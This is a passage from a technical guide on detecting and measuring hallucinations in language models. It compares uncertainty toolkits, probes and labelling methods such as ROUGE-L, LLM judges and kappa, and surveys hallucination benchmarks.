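The second and third answers are in the wrong order, so the method assigns each of them their average, 0.5. A real calibration set needs far more answers, and the example code in TruthTorchLM's documentation uses 1,000. Calibration barely changes the order of the answers, so it has little effect on AUROC, but it lets a developer set a meaningful threshold or average the scores of several detectors.

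For long texts, a language model first splits the answer into claims. The library then applies a "claim check method" to each one. Some of these methods turn the claim into a question so that a detector for short answers can score it. Others work on claims directly, and the sample settings for one of these use three questions per claim and two answers per question. Biographies in the Llama part of the comparison below average about 35 claims, so this method would generate roughly 210 short answers for one biography.

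The evaluation function runs a list of detectors on a dataset, labels the model's answers and computes AUROC and other measures. An LLM judge can label short answers by comparing each one with a reference. Claims in long texts have no reference answer, so the library labels them with SAFE, the Google-based procedure described in the previous section.

### TruthTorchLM's comparison of methods

Yaldiz and colleagues used the library to compare 16 detectors. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and 50 requests for biographies from the FActScore dataset. These are some of the AUROC values for Llama-3 8B:

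| Method | What it needs | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | token probabilities, labels | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
| SAPLMA | hidden states, labels | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |
| Semantic entropy | token probabilities, several samples | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| P(True) | token probabilities, one short request | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 |
| Stated confidence | text only | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |

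SAPLMA is a probe trained on labelled hidden states, and LARS uses labelled answers to learn how to turn token probabilities into a score. Labels helped on short answers. SAPLMA beat semantic entropy by 0.051 on trivia and 0.116 on mathematics, without needing extra samples.

On biographies, SAPLMA fell 0.031 behind. The gap is small, the comparison gives no error margins, and claims from the same biography are likely to be right or wrong together, so the order of the two could change in another test. All the methods scored much closer together on biographies, from 0.636 to 0.698, than on TriviaQA, where they ranged from 0.523 to 0.861. Stated confidence, one of the methods that need the least computation and data, came first on biographies. For long texts, this comparison gives a developer little reason to generate extra samples or collect labelled training data before trying methods that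 need neither. None of the methods would be reliable alone, since even the best ranked a false claim as more doubtful than a true one in only about 70% of pairs.

Errors in the labels may explain part of the narrowing. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, and true and false claims are equally common, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(true AUROC − 0.5)

SAFE's verdicts don't always match those of human annotators. If, for example, one in five of the labels here were wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score only 0.68. Label errors lower a better detector's score more than a worse one's, which brings the scores closer together.

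Turning claims into questions may also have hurt some methods. Yaldiz and colleagues note that most detectors in the library were designed for short answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about probes built for long texts. The token-level probe of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.85 on long factual answers from a similar Llama model, although with different texts and labels. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* reports that a lightweight probe performed about as well as methods that need many samples, with up to 100 times less computation. Developers who want a probe for long answers should train it on labelled passages from long answers, then check that it beats stated confidence on new passages.

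### LM-Polygraph and UQLM

LM-Polygraph is useful for comparing many uncertainty methods on one model. Its documentation rates each method's compute and memory demands, and lists whether it needs training data and whether it can score individual claims. The library also works with vLLM, software for running open-weight models quickly, and with any service that has an OpenAI-compatible API.

LM-Polygraph's current documentation lists several methods that need training data, although Yaldiz and colleagues write that the toolkit has no supervised methods. One listed method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a hidden state lies from those of the training examples, adjusted for how widely the examples vary in each direction. A large distance suggests that the input is unusual, which can be a warning sign. Unlike a hallucination probe, the method doesn't learn directly from examples of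 hallucinations.

UQLM is aimed more at application developers. Its documentation compares the delay and cost that each group of methods adds. Claim-level scoring is the slowest, because the library must generate several texts and compare each claim with all of them.

UQLM can score the claims in a long answer, delete those below a chosen threshold, and rebuild the text from the rest. In the documented example, the claim that Suthida Bajrasudhabimalalakshana was born on 3 June 1978 scores 0.95 and stays in. This removes details that vary between samples, but it would keep a false date that the model repeats every time.

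Both libraries change quickly. CVS Health's *Release Notes* (2026) show that UQLM gained calibration in October 2025, claim-level scoring in January 2026 and a detector for faulty program code in May 2026. In November 2025, the project replaced the default model that labels answers when a developer tunes a combination of scores. Labels from before and after that change may differ, so anyone who compares results over time should record which version they used.

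The access labels in these libraries can be misleading. LM-Polygraph labels perplexity "white-box", although perplexity needs only token probabilities and works with some commercial APIs. UQLM uses the same label for token-probability methods in general. Semantic entropy is white-box in LM-Polygraph but grey-box in TruthTorchLM. UQLM lists two versions of it, a text-only one as black-box and one that uses token probabilities as white-box. Developers should check which values a method needs rather than rely on its label.

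### Software for training and storing probes

The hallucination_probes repository covers most of the steps in building a token-level probe. SourcePulse's *hallucination_probes*, a third-party summary, lists training code, a demonstration that displays scores as the model writes, and a procedure for labelling the entities in a text using a language model with web search. The released data include annotations for HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The probes read hidden states, not token probabilities as the summary states. The summary also reports that the repository's documentation names no licence and that the code had last changed six months earlier. A company would need to resolve the licence before building a product on the code.

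Kwieciński releases feature-probes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and provides a single command that trains a probe on Llama. He has tested the code on two models and expects it to work with any standard model from the Hugging Face `transformers` library. He describes the project as work in progress and has not published a packaged release.

Training a probe means running the language model over every example to obtain its hidden states. Storing the hidden states lets a developer try another layer or another set of labels without running the model again, but the files can be very large. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 entries, which take about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. All 32 layers take about 262 kilobytes per token, so 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would fill about 131 gigabytes. Keeping only one layer reduces this to about 4 gigabytes.

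Two projects outside the main hallucination toolkits already store hidden states. swiss-ai's *apertus-probes* saves them from all layers and can train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. Its probes predict how wrong a model's answer is on classification and multiple-choice questions, so they don't locate false claims in free text. lmprobe's *Language Model Probe Library* is a general tool intended mainly for detecting chatbot misuse. It can publish stored hidden states as a dataset, so others can train probes without running the language model. It also saves trained probes and compares them with simple baselines such as sentence length.

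Reusing a trained probe on another model is harder. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary probes are specific to one language model. The entries of a hidden state have different meanings in different models, so weights learned on one model don't fit another. The hprobes library, which reads individual neurons inside the layers, can save a hallucination probe and score it on a different model. Its documented example uses two versions of the same Gemma model, and transfer between those is much easier than between unrelated models.

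The main toolkits don't combine these features. UQLM documents methods that use token probabilities, but none that use hidden states. TruthTorchLM includes SAPLMA, but its documentation doesn't mention stored hidden states or ready-trained probes, though the code may support them. A developer who wants to train several probes on the same hidden states may therefore have to combine two libraries.

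### Five questions for choosing a method

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) groups methods by their access to the model, their need for training and their need for samples. Yaldiz and colleagues use the same criteria in their advice on selection and add the availability of documents. With one more question about timing, they form a practical procedure:

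1. Is there a source document? If the answer must follow a text, check each claim against it with an entailment classifier or an LLM judge. If there is no fixed source but reliable references exist, retrieve the relevant passages and check against those.
2. What access is there to the model? Hidden-state methods need an open-weight model. Token-probability methods also work with APIs that return the probabilities. Otherwise, the choice is between stated confidence, sampling, judges and outside evidence.
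3. Are there labels? A few hundred labelled answers can be enough to compare methods and set a threshold. Training a probe usually takes more, and the labels should come from the kind of text the detector will meet.
4. Can the system afford several samples? If so, consider semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT. If not, use a method that needs only the original answer.
5. Must the score arrive during generation? Token probabilities and token-level probes can provide one at each step. Methods that check claims must wait at least until a sentence is complete.

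The answers narrow the list but aren't enough to pick the best method. For GPT-4o-mini, a method that queries several language models had an AUROC of 0.933 on GSM8K but only 0.671 on biographies. Stated confidence did better on trivia (0.836) than on mathematics (0.652). Yaldiz and colleagues therefore advise testing the remaining methods on data from the intended task. They also suggest calibrating the best ones and combining their scores, such as by averaging. Earlier research found that combinations can outperform single methods, but using a combination requires running every method in it.

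### A medical chatbot on an open-weight model

Suppose a hospital runs a health chatbot on Llama 3.1 8B and wants to mark doubtful statements while the patient is reading. The chatbot answers general questions, so there is no single source document, but the hospital has drug references it trusts. The hospital can also read the model's hidden states. It can start with the HealthBench annotations and ask clinicians to label some of the chatbot's own answers.

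A token-level hallucination probe is the natural first detector because the score must be available during generation. If the chatbot writes "Adults can take up to 6 g of paracetamol a day" (the usual maximum is 4 g), the probe may give "6 g" a high score, and the system can then look up the dose in the drug reference. Sampling can be a slower second check. Ten samples for each of 10,000 daily answers would require 100,000 extra generations, but sampling only the most doubtful tenth of answers would reduce this to 10,000.

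The hospital should run the reference check on every dose, including those the probe doesn't flag. A wrong dose can do serious harm, and the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues missed about four in ten hallucinated entities at a 10% false positive rate. The probe can help find errors in the rest of the answer.

Medical text may also cause distribution shift, because developers often train probes on biographies and encyclopedia topics. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and Brzozowski (2025) found that all the detectors they analysed performed close to random on data unlike their training data, and traced much of the leading method's success on RAGTruth, a common test dataset, to a spurious pattern in the data. *Simple Factuality Probes*, by contrast, reports that its probes generalised to out-of-distribution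 model outputs. The hospital can't tell in advance which result will apply to its chatbot, so it needs a test set of the chatbot's medical answers. If it later changes the language model, it will have to train and test the probe again.

### A document assistant behind a closed API

Suppose a law firm uses a commercial model to answer questions about contracts. The source document is available, and source faithfulness is the right standard. The firm can't read the model's hidden states, so it can't use probes on the model that writes the answers. It should split each answer into claims and compare them with the relevant clauses. TruthTorchLM includes a fact-checker for this purpose, MiniCheck, which needs only the text, without extra samples.

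Sampling is a poor substitute for this check, because the model may repeat the same wrong notice period in every sample. Bouchard and Chauhan designed UQLM's methods for "closed-book" detection, in which the detector has no source text to consult (*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, 2025). For the law firm, UQLM is therefore most useful as a second signal. If the API returns token probabilities, finding the lowest one requires no extra model calls and may point to a doubtful number or name.

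A lawyer can wait a few seconds for an answer about a contract, so the firm doesn't need a score for each token as it appears. To set a threshold, the firm needs some labelled examples, which should include claims that are true in general but absent from the contract.

Some requests, such as making an email sound friendlier, don't need a fact check. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a small classifier that separates factual prompts from creative writing, code and opinion. It classified 96.4% of validation examples correctly and takes about 12 milliseconds. Only prompts it labels factual go on to a token-level detector and an entailment model, which saves computation. But a factual question it mislabels doesn't get checked, so the firm would be safer sending every question about a contract straight to the detector.

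## Labelling answers for training and testing

Developers train and test a detector on labelled answers, so the labelling rule determines what the detector finds. Suppose the question is when Marie Curie married, the reference answer is "1895", and the model writes "She married Pierre Curie in Sceaux in 1895." The place is correct, but the reference doesn't mention it. This answer is a hallucination under source faithfulness but not under factual correctness. A probe trained under the stricter rule may learn to flag added detail, and a test that uses the same rule will count those flags as correct.

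### Paired examples and the model's own answers

With paired examples, the developer starts with a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same prompt, such as "They married in 1895" and "They married in 1898". The labels are known in advance, because a person wrote the false version or a program altered a true one. The developer passes both texts through the model and records the hidden states. Pairs take little work to label and provide equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same question, a probe can't succeed just by recognising difficult questions.

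The drawback of these answer pairs is that the model wrote neither answer. When it processes a supplied year such as "1898", its hidden states may reflect that it would have written a different year, and a probe can learn to detect that mismatch. A deployed detector checks only answers the model produced, including wrong ones to which it gave a high probability. A good score on pairs is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in practice.

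False answers written deliberately can also differ from correct ones in style. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the hallucinated answers in HaluEval, a popular dataset in which ChatGPT wrote many of them, tended to be longer than the correct ones. A probe trained on such data could do fairly well by measuring length.

The alternative is to let the model answer a set of questions and label what it writes. This captures real errors, but each answer must be judged, and the developer can still distort the data when choosing which answers to keep. For their trivia data, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. This reduces labelling mistakes, but it removes the questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. They then balanced the two groups, which fixed the hallucination rate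 in the data at 50%.

The answers don't always have to come from the model that the detector will monitor. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe for one model learned almost as well from another model's labelled answers as from its own model's. Unlike most paired examples, those answers contained errors that a model had made without being told to.

### Labels from word overlap

The cheapest way to label a model's own answer is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for grading summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, the answer n words and the reference m words, then

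ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

The developer treats any answer that scores below a threshold as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues list four earlier papers on detectors that used ROUGE-L with thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5, and some also used a measure of sentence similarity.

Two examples from *The Illusion of Progress* show how this can fail in both directions at a threshold of 0.3:

| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label | Truth |
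|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 2 / 13 ≈ 0.15 | hallucinated | correct |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 2 / 4 = 0.50 | correct | wrong |

When the reference is one word long, a correct answer of n words gets a ROUGE-L score of 2 / (n + 1), so any correct answer of six words or more falls below 0.3. The label then depends largely on whether the model wrote a full sentence. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google users, ROUGE-L labelled only 7.8% of Mistral-7B's answers correct, while an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled 39.0% correct.

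Labels that track length favour detectors that track length. *The Illusion of Progress* scored the same detectors on the same answers with both kinds of label. These are mean AUROC values for Mistral-7B on three datasets, without example answers in the prompt:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | LLM judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
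| eRank | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |

Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers vary, and eRank measures how many dimensions the hidden states of one answer occupy. With ROUGE-L labels, answer length alone beat every detector in the study. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy performed best, and length's score fell by more than 0.25. Length still did better than guessing because this model's wrong answers tend to be longer. Eigenscore had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length on this model, which probably explains much of its success with ROUGE-L labels.

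The paper's most striking figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divided the difference by the lower score; the drop is 31% of the original score. The change of labels also mattered less for some models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the judge's labels raised the mean AUROC of both semantic entropy and perplexity by about 0.01, but eRank, which had ranked first among the established detectors, dropped to fourth.

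Shorter answers reduce the problem. When the prompt included five questions with brief answers, perplexity on Llama had almost the same AUROC under both kinds of label. On Mistral, the difference between the two AUROCs remained large, at 0.777 against 0.635.

To check which labels were better, three people judged 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 74% of the LLM judge's. The researchers chose many of these answers because the two methods disagreed on them, so the percentages exaggerate how often either method is wrong on ordinary answers.

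A more sophisticated similarity measure isn't an easy fix. The same paper compared ROUGE-L with four alternatives, including BERTScore, which uses word vectors to compare meaning. When the prompt contained no example answers, ROUGE-L was best at separating the answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected, with AUROC values of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. Its ranking of answers is thus more useful than its labels, and the usual threshold causes many of the errors.

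### Human labels and kappa

Valjakka and colleagues built a set of human labels to test automatic labelling methods. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (which invites common misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, comparing each specific claim with the reference answer and, if that didn't settle it, consulting Wikipedia or searching the web. By these labels, 38.0% of Gemma's answers, 44.7% of Llama's and 51.0% of Mistral's contained a hallucination. HotpotQA was the hardest dataset, with hallucinations in 72.3% of answers, compared with about 30% for the other two.

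The two formulas from the first section serve as labelling rules here, with a short reference answer as the text R. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and R is "Paris", they give these labels, where 1 means hallucinated:

| Answer | Source faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | 1 | 0 |
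| I am not sure | 0 | 0 |

The rules differ only on the correct answer with a true addition.

Published labels don't always follow either rule. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, and in one of its settings Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions. A detector would score better on that data by flagging "I don't know", although developers often want a model to abstain. The paper's judge prompt also has no instruction about false additions, so the judge might accept a correct name followed by a wrong date.

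A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the 900 answers and agreed with the first on 271 of them, or 90.3%. Some of that agreement would occur even if both had guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

- p_o is the observed share of items with the same label.
- p_e is the share expected if each annotator kept the same overall rate of 1s and 0s but assigned them at random.

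A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Expected chance agreement, p_e, was about 0.50, so κ ≈ (0.903 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.81. The exact value was 0.808, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.729 to 0.879. Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA (0.690) than on HotpotQA (0.832), although the sample from each dataset was small. Two people following the same written instructions disagreed on about one answer in ten, and that rate is a realistic benchmark for an LLM judge.

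### What the judge's prompt asks for

Valjakka and colleagues then had seven LLM judges label the 900 answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt contained the stricter standard and an instruction not to use outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt contained the looser standard and a note that a claim can be absent from the reference without contradicting it.

This table gives the kappa between several labelling methods and the first annotator. Each column contains 300 answers by one model:

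| Labelling method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 0.530 | 0.498 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual-correctness prompt | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.712 | 0.740 | 0.693 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.706 |
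| ROUGE-L, fitted threshold | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.385 |
| Strict entailment | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.049 |

GPT-5.4's labels for Mistral changed the most. The annotator had labelled 153 answers as hallucinated and 147 as not. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 but also 144 of the other 147. It agreed with the annotator on 52% of the answers, when chance would give 51%, so kappa was 0.021. Under the factual-correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged only 40 answers and missed 17 hallucinations, so agreement rose to 81% and kappa to 0.619.

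Claude Opus 4.7 rose only from 0.693 to 0.706 on the same answers. Its labels were already close to factual correctness under the faithfulness prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude were the two most capable judges in the study, so capability doesn't explain the difference, and Valjakka and colleagues did not identify the cause. The law firm in the previous section, which needs source faithfulness, therefore can't assume that a judge applies the strict standard just because the prompt describes it.

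The entailment classifier marked an answer as hallucinated if the probability that the reference entailed it was below 0.5. In at least 98% of its errors, it marked an answer as hallucinated that the annotator had accepted. A reference such as "Melbourne" can hardly entail a whole sentence about the city. Even with the best threshold for each set, chosen using the human labels, kappa was between 0.217 and 0.395.

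ROUGE-L did better once its threshold was fitted to human labels, but the fitted values were only 0.03 to 0.07, far below the usual 0.3. At these low thresholds it mostly missed hallucinations instead of wrongly flagging correct answers, so the kind of error it tends to make depends on the threshold.

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and included a decision tree, which might have explained the improvement. To separate the two effects, the researchers wrote a short and a structured version of each prompt and ran all four with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers:

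| Criterion in the prompt | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion made a large difference in both formats. Adding structure barely raised agreement under factual correctness and lowered it under source faithfulness. The short factual-correctness prompt had no decision tree and mainly added one rule, which developers can adopt with almost no effort: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

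Small judges were less dependable, and a few easy test cases are not enough to validate a judge. All seven judges passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with extra true information, but Llama-3-8B missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations under the factual-correctness prompt.

### Additions, length and other limits

An experiment that removed true additions from answers gave further evidence that these additions cause many of the false flags. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each of the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted down to its core. The model could delete words but not add, change or reorder them. People then checked the results and rejected two. The remaining 138 answers averaged 16 words, down from 48.

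In one case, the question was which city the River Yarra flows through. The original answer named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged the full answer but accepted the shortened one. It flagged 73 of the 138 original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). The label changed from hallucinated to correct in 45 cases and from correct to hallucinated in only four. It flagged 28 answers both times, so additions explain much of the error but not all of it.

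Longer answers are harder to label even with the right criterion. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the three judges with the highest overall agreement differed from the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Another 258 answers were cut off at the length limit. Claude's kappa fell from 0.81 on complete answers to 0.58 on these truncated ones, while the second human's fell from 0.83 to 0.75. The best judges therefore came close to replacing a second annotator on short, complete answers, but not on long ones.

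The study covers English questions with short reference answers and three fairly small models. The main comparison uses one annotator's labels, with no discussion to settle disagreements, and the researchers didn't record how often annotators needed outside sources. They collected no human labels for source faithfulness, so a "false positive" here is judged only against factual correctness. A judge that scores badly in the table might still suit a task where a text must strictly support the answers.

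A judge's results can also change when it labels the same answers again. With the same prompt, GPT-5-mini's kappa on Llama's answers was 0.756 in the main experiment and 0.811 in the later comparison of prompt formats.

### Labelling entities in long texts

Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label individual entities in long texts. They then used these labels to train and test their token-level probes.

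They began with questions that call for many specific details. LongFact, an existing set, supplied 2,280 prompts. They added a set about ten times larger, LongFact++, with questions on 1,000 narrow topics, biographies, famous American court cases and research topics for which the model had to cite references. Each prompt also asked for as many names, dates, numbers and places as possible. The model under study wrote an answer of up to 2,048 tokens, and Claude 4 Sonnet labelled it in four steps:

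1. It picked out the shortest piece of text that contained each entity, such as a name, date or citation.
2. It searched the web for evidence.
3. It labelled the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".
4. A program matched the entity to its exact position in the answer, so that every token inside it received the same label.

The researchers discarded entities that they couldn't confidently match. Claim-checking systems such as SAFE lose track of the original tokens when they rewrite the text as separate claims, and working with exact pieces of text avoids this problem.

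Items marked "Insufficient Information" count as hallucinated, which places the labels between factual accuracy and source faithfulness. A true but obscure detail is labelled a hallucination if the search finds no support for it, much as it would be if answers had to be faithful to the web. A probe trained on these labels could learn to flag obscure facts as well as false claims.

Models often refused to answer questions about less famous court cases. A probe can learn little from refusals, so the researchers limited the prompts to well-known cases. The legal data are therefore less informative about obscure cases, where a lawyer might most need a warning.

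Half of the labelled items in one test set were no longer than five tokens, and dates, people and organisations were the most common types. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase rather than just an entity, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". This catches false relations between real entities, but it also labels many harmless tokens as hallucinated.

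Obeso and colleagues audited the labels in two ways. First, a person used web search to label 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 92%. The corresponding kappa depends on how common hallucinations were in the sample. It would be 0.68 if the person and Claude had each marked half of the entities as hallucinated, but 0.50 if each had marked one in five.

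For the second check, the researchers paraphrased passages from Wikipedia and planted errors in them, so they knew the correct labels in advance. Across 100 texts, Claude found 729 of the 904 planted errors, or 80.6%. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The second error rate is a serious problem when most entities are correct. Suppose a text contains 100 entities, of which 20 are hallucinated. At these rates, Claude would label about 16 of the 20 as hallucinated and about 13 of the 80 correct ones, so nearly half of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. The real share could be lower, since a planted error in a Wikipedia passage may be harder to notice than an invented citation, or higher, since correct facts from Wikipedia are unusually easy to confirm.

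Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that such errors limit how well a probe can learn and how far anyone can trust its test results. A probe that correctly accepts an obscure fact is marked wrong if Claude failed to find evidence for it. If the probe has learned the same mistake from its training labels, it is marked right for repeating it. A smaller test set with careful human labels could reveal the problem, but more training data labelled the same way wouldn't.

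### A labelling procedure

Developers can avoid many of these problems by checking the labels before they train or compare detectors. The hospital with the medical chatbot from the previous section might check its labels as follows.

1. **Write the criterion.** The chatbot answers general questions, so the hospital chooses factual correctness. The instructions should state what to do with true additions, refusals, vague answers and false details beside a correct answer. They also need a rule for claims that nobody can verify. A separate "unverifiable" label keeps these apart from false claims, and the hospital can decide later whether to include them in training.

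2. **Label a sample by hand.** Two clinicians independently label a few hundred of the chatbot's own answers, without seeing the judge's labels. The sample should include long answers, on which judges do worse. If the clinicians' kappa is low, the hospital should clarify the instructions and try again with new answers. They then discuss their remaining disagreements and agree on final labels. If the detector will score entities, the clinicians should label entities too, because a judge that works on whole answers may fail at smaller units.

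3. **Compare the judge with the sample.** The judge's prompt should contain the same criterion as the clinicians' instructions. The hospital can use part of the sample to improve the prompt and the rest to measure the judge's errors, since a prompt adjusted to particular answers will look too good on them. It should record the exact prompt and model version, and repeat the comparison whenever either changes.

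4. **Report errors in both directions.** The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of hallucinations that it misses. Kappa combines the two and can hide a large difference.

Two judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues illustrate the last step. Both labelled the same 300 answers from Mistral-7B:

| Judge and prompt | Kappa | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinations missed |
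|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, faithfulness | 0.213 | 89 of 147 (61%) | 28 of 153 (18%) |
| Llama-3-8B, factual correctness | 0.218 | 2 of 147 (1%) | 117 of 153 (76%) |

The kappas are almost equal, but the labels would produce very different detectors. Qwen's labels mark most correct answers as hallucinated, so a probe trained on them would tend to raise false alarms. Llama's labels mark three-quarters of the hallucinations as correct, so a probe trained on them could fail to flag wrong doses in a medical chatbot's answers.

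## Measuring how often a model hallucinates

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and published rates differ both in what they count and in what they divide by. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 wrongly, and abstained on 1. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 wrongly, and abstained on 52. Three formulas in current use turn these results into very different rates:

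| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 75% | 26% |
| questions the model attempted | 76% | 54% |
| questions the model didn't get right | 99% | 33% |

OpenAI reports the first rate. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a knowledge graph, calculates how often a model is wrong about a whole entity and, as in the second row, leaves abstentions out of the denominator. The third formula comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A reader who sees only "54%" and "33%" could easily think they came from two different models.

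Access to web search also changes the rate. HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more questions. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it.

The measured hallucination rate also depends heavily on the labelling rule. On HalluHard's research questions, Claude with search had an error rate of 7% when the researchers checked only whether the cited source existed, and 29.5% when they checked whether the source supported the claim.

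### What the main benchmarks ask

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that later stages of training have reduced such misconceptions. A good TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model handles obscure facts.

SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), tests recall with 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that shouldn't change over time. The questions were meant to be hard for the best models of 2024, and GPT-4o answered fewer than half correctly. Short answers are easy to grade, but the paper doesn't establish whether a model that does better on these questions also does better in long texts.

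*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the set by about three-quarters, to 1,000 questions, though many of the removed questions weren't faulty. The largest cuts removed 1,231 questions that shared a source document and 809 whose source websites restricted use of their content. Other cuts removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and resolved conflicts between sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, was 55.1% on the original set and 55.6% on the smaller one.

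HalluLens contains a similar test called PreciseWikiQA. Bang and colleagues point out that SimpleQA tests whether answers are true, so it counts a falsehood learned from the training data as an error, even though their narrower definition of hallucination excludes it.

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers specialist knowledge. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. For one question, quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a model must give the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

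A language model writes questions from authoritative sources and filters out ambiguous questions. The tested models can't use search, and their prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, "25" is partially correct if the reference answer is 24.8.

Summarisation tests measure source faithfulness. The model is given the document, so a low hallucination rate on these tests is not evidence that it will recall facts reliably without a document. Some newer tests apply the same standard to professional work. In the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the task's documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

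| Benchmark | What it tests | How abstentions count |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | repeating misconceptions | as truthful |
| SimpleQA | recall of short facts | as a separate category |
| PreciseWikiQA in HalluLens | consistency with training data | outside the hallucination rate |
| AA-Omniscience | recall of specialist facts | as 0 points, against −1 for an error |
| Summarisation tests | faithfulness to a document | varies |

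### Facts that appear once in the training data

Kalai and colleagues explain why language models make errors. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which developers then adjust in post-training, for example to follow instructions.

The first step of the argument links writing to classification. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. A base model can serve as the classifier if we call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

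err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the base model's output that is wrong.
- err_c is the share of statements that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

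If no classifier can separate true statements from false ones, a well-calibrated base model must produce many false statements. Birthdays are an example, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a general pattern.

For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

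err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

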